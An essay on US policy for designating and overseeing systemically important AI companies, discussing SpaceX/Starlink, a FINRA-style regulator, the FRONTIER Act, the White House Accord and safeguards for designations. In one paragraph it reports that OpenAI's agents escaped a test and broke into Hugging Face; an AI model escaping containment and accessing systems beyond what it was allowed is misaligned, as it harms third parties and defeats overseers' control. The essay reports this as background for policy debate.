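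Under Google's proposal, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that participation would be voluntary at first and later required to release a model in the United States.

Under Thomas's more detailed proposal for such a body, any company with a model trained using at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to follow its rules. Independent board members would outnumber those from industry by two or three, and only the board could remove its members. Examiners would audit developers' practices as well as test their models. A developer could appeal a penalty to the board, then to the supervising agency, and finally to a federal court. A charge on companies that supply computing would fund the body, which could then pay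 engineers about $1 million a year, more than Congress lets ordinary agencies pay.

Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to the credit ratings that banks bought for their own mortgage securities before 2008. They also worry that board members who start out independent may develop conflicts of interest. They propose paying for the writing of safety standards entirely with money from outside the industry, and spending the companies' contributions on shared testing equipment. That would protect against industry influence better than relying on the number of independent board members, but it would require a source of outside funding.

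The FINRA model is also poorly suited to systemic designation because its proposed tests concern what AI models can do. Its examiners would have no reason to ask whether Starlink could pay for new satellites. Thomas includes a power to designate individual companies, but he intends it for developers that arrange their business to avoid the membership threshold.

Second, a private body probably could not make the final decision. Courts require a government agency to control private bodies that exercise public power. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not expel a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The same reasoning would probably require a government agency to approve any binding designation. Thomas sees the board's protection from dismissal by the president as an advantage of the model, but the agency would not have that protection.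 He would also have the agency set the membership threshold, because established companies would otherwise set it to suit themselves.

None of the four candidates has all the necessary expertise. CISA and the sector regulators could identify the critical services, the Council's staff could study the group's debts, and a FINRA-style body could test the group's models. One agency would need to make the decision and answer for it, using all three kinds of expertise. Making one agency responsible would not be enough by itself. Before 2008, AIG had a federal supervisor for the whole group, and that supervisor missed the danger in one small unit.

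### Where policy stands in December 2026

None of the main American measures includes a systemic designation.

| Measure | Status | What it would do about companies | What it would do about models |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA-style body | Proposal | Audit developers' practices | Test them before release |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed in September; voluntary | Safety teams, outside auditors and board reviews | Technical safety controls |
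| FRONTIER Act | House bill | Yearly audits, with closer assessment of the largest developers | Reports before release; emergency suspensions |
| AI Bubble Transparency Act | Senate bill | Measure how much financial firms have at stake in AI companies | Nothing |
| Attorneys general's letter | Request to Congress | Put safety decisions in the hands of people free from profit pressure | Federal testing and standards |

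SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Accord on September 29. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The Accord mentions future laws only vaguely. In December the signatories agreed to form safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce plans for technical controls by December 31. They are to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and "aim" to have held a meeting of an independent board committee by then. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

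The Accord applies to companies but addresses the safety of their models. An audit could satisfy it without examining SpaceX's debt or Starlink's backup systems. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest cloud providers, are not among the six signatories. At SpaceX, Musk's voting control would also limit the board committee's independence.

The administration may still do more. Trump plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October, which gave it until about mid-February (120 days). The task force has commissioned a report on three areas of risk. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists critical infrastructure protection among them, and designation is most likely to come up there.

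The FRONTIER Act has more legal substance. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), it would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write rules, receive incident reports and license private organizations to check developers. The bill sorts developers by computing, revenue and spending on AI. PolicyRisk puts the revenue threshold for "very large" developers at $5 billion, which SpaceX's AI unit passed in one quarter.

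Those thresholds measure a developer's size, and the bill's duties concern catastrophes that the developer's models might cause. In PolicyRisk's summary, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of this kind. Starlink's dependence on the group's finances would be outside the bill's main purpose.

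The bill would also give one office a lot of power. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so an administration could release companies from the rules more easily than it could add them. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz warns that if the Under Secretary chose not to enforce the law, nobody else could, because the bill would permanently override state laws on the subject.

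The AI Bubble Transparency Act, which Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal introduced in June, comes closest to addressing the financial side of systemic importance. The Office of Financial Research, which supports the Council, would collect data on what banks, insurers and funds have invested in or lent to chipmakers, data centers, cloud companies and AI developers. The Council would then publish a report and recommend action, according to AIMA's *U.S. Senate Introduces AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026). The data would help show who would lose money if SpaceX or CoreWeave failed, without requiring anyone to judge which companies are indispensable. The bill would be a sensible first step whatever Congress decides about designation.

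After OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, the attorneys general of 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa wrote to Congress in September to warn of a threat to the financial system and critical infrastructure. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) lists their demands, which are mostly about model safety. The attorneys general also want Congress to leave state laws in force, which puts them at odds with the FRONTIER Act.

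Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it passes them first. The FRONTIER Act was still with two House committees in the autumn, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Democrats did well in the November elections, and Smith thinks the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026). Sponsors could add a designation if they reintroduce their bills next year.

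### When the government is a customer

The US government buys launches and satellite service from SpaceX, so it has reasons to treat the company unusually well or badly. Officials who need cheap launches might overlook thin cash reserves. Officials in a dispute with Musk might threaten SpaceX with expensive regulatory duties, much as Trump threatened its contracts in June 2025. The AI task force has the same conflict of interest, because its chair, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence, and national security agencies use SpaceX's Starshield.

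A dispute with Anthropic shows how a government can use a label to punish a company. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department then labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. A federal judge in California blocked much of the government's action in March, finding that it was probably retaliation. An appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related order. Court review gave Anthropic some protection, but the label could harm the company before the cases ended.

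The export controls on Anthropic's models that June raised a similar concern. Thomas writes that the government lifted them after informal negotiations, so outsiders could not tell what standard the company had met. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes how a group led by the National Security Agency then drew up a framework for testing models before release. The administration finished it in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked for its publication so that Congress could use it in drafting a law. Secret criteria would be even worse for designation, because nobody could check whether officials had treated SpaceX and Amazon alike.

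### How long a designation would last

Under the Council's voting rule, a Treasury Secretary can block any new designation, and a new administration can replace enough members to remove existing designations. AI policy has already changed this sharply. Klare (2026) recounts in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that Trump ordered officials in January 2025 to end his predecessor's measures on advanced AI, then issued two directives in June 2026 that were more cautious.

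These reversals do the most harm to slow remedies. British banks had about five years to build their ring-fences, which is longer than a four-year American presidential term. If SpaceX expected the next administration to lift its designation, hiring lawyers to delay a ring-fence would cost much less than refinancing its bonds.

Rules that apply automatically are harder to undo. An American bank comes under stricter supervision once its assets pass a threshold set by law, and the Council doesn't have to vote. Congress can change the law, as it did in 2018 when it raised the main threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion, but that required majorities in both chambers.

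### Safeguards

An AI law could similarly list any company whose critical customers would need more than, say, 100 service-months in total to switch to other suppliers. Officials would vote only on exceptions and have to publish their reasons. Of the three hypothetical companies scored earlier, A (135) and B (210) would be on the list and C (30) would not. Officials could still manipulate the count by choosing which services were critical, so that choice should go through public comment.

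The company should see the evidence and get a hearing before it takes on any duties, as companies do under section 113. Agencies that buy from the company know a lot about how hard it would be to replace, so they should submit evidence but not vote on the designation. The law should forbid the government from awarding or canceling a contract because of a designation.

Courts should be able to review releases as well as designations. Section 113 expressly gives only the designated company a right to sue, so no one had a clear way to challenge Prudential's release, even if the reasons for it were weak. Congress could let state attorneys general or critical customers challenge a release. Judges would need to see classified evidence about Starshield in private.

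Officials should reassess every designation on a fixed schedule, perhaps every two years, and sooner after a large merger. Each designation should continue until they publish a finding that the company no longer meets the test. If designations expired automatically, an administration that opposed them could end them by doing nothing.

These safeguards would create a public record that a judge or the next Congress could use, but they would not stop a president from dismissing the officials in charge.

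### American companies with foreign users

Most of Starlink's markets are outside the United States, and their governments have little influence over SpaceX. Poland pays about $50 million a year for Starlink terminals in Ukraine. When its foreign minister suggested in March 2025 that Poland might need another supplier if SpaceX proved unreliable, Musk called him a "small man" on X. A customer that important should be able to appeal to a regulator.

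Bank supervisors divide this work between countries. The home country supervises the whole group, while host countries supervise the local business and join the home supervisor in planning for the group's failure. For SpaceX, American officials would examine the group's finances and satellites. Each host country would report which of its hospitals and rescue services have no connection other than Starlink, since American officials would not know. Host countries can also attach conditions to Starlink's local radio licenses, although a country with no alternative to Starlink could hardly make a credible threat to cancel them.

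A foreign government that acted alone would risk retaliation. After the EU fined X €120 million in December 2025, the United States barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the EU's digital rules, from entering the country.

Nguyen and colleagues expect allies to distrust an industry-funded American body, and would reserve seats on it for allied governments. Thomas would keep foreign companies off the board because they could not get security clearances. These positions are compatible, since a British official could hold a seat without any British company having a vote. For the long run, Thomas favors Google's idea that each country should test its own companies' models and accept other countries' results.

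Mutual recognition could work for tests of a model's abilities, because those abilities are much the same everywhere. It would work less well for assessments of dependence, because a service that is easy to replace in Texas may be irreplaceable in a remote part of Chile. It also would not help when the home government interrupts the service, as the United States did when it blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models. Allies would need a separate agreement requiring the United States to warn them before restricting a service their hospitals relied on and, unless the danger was immediate, to give them time to switch.
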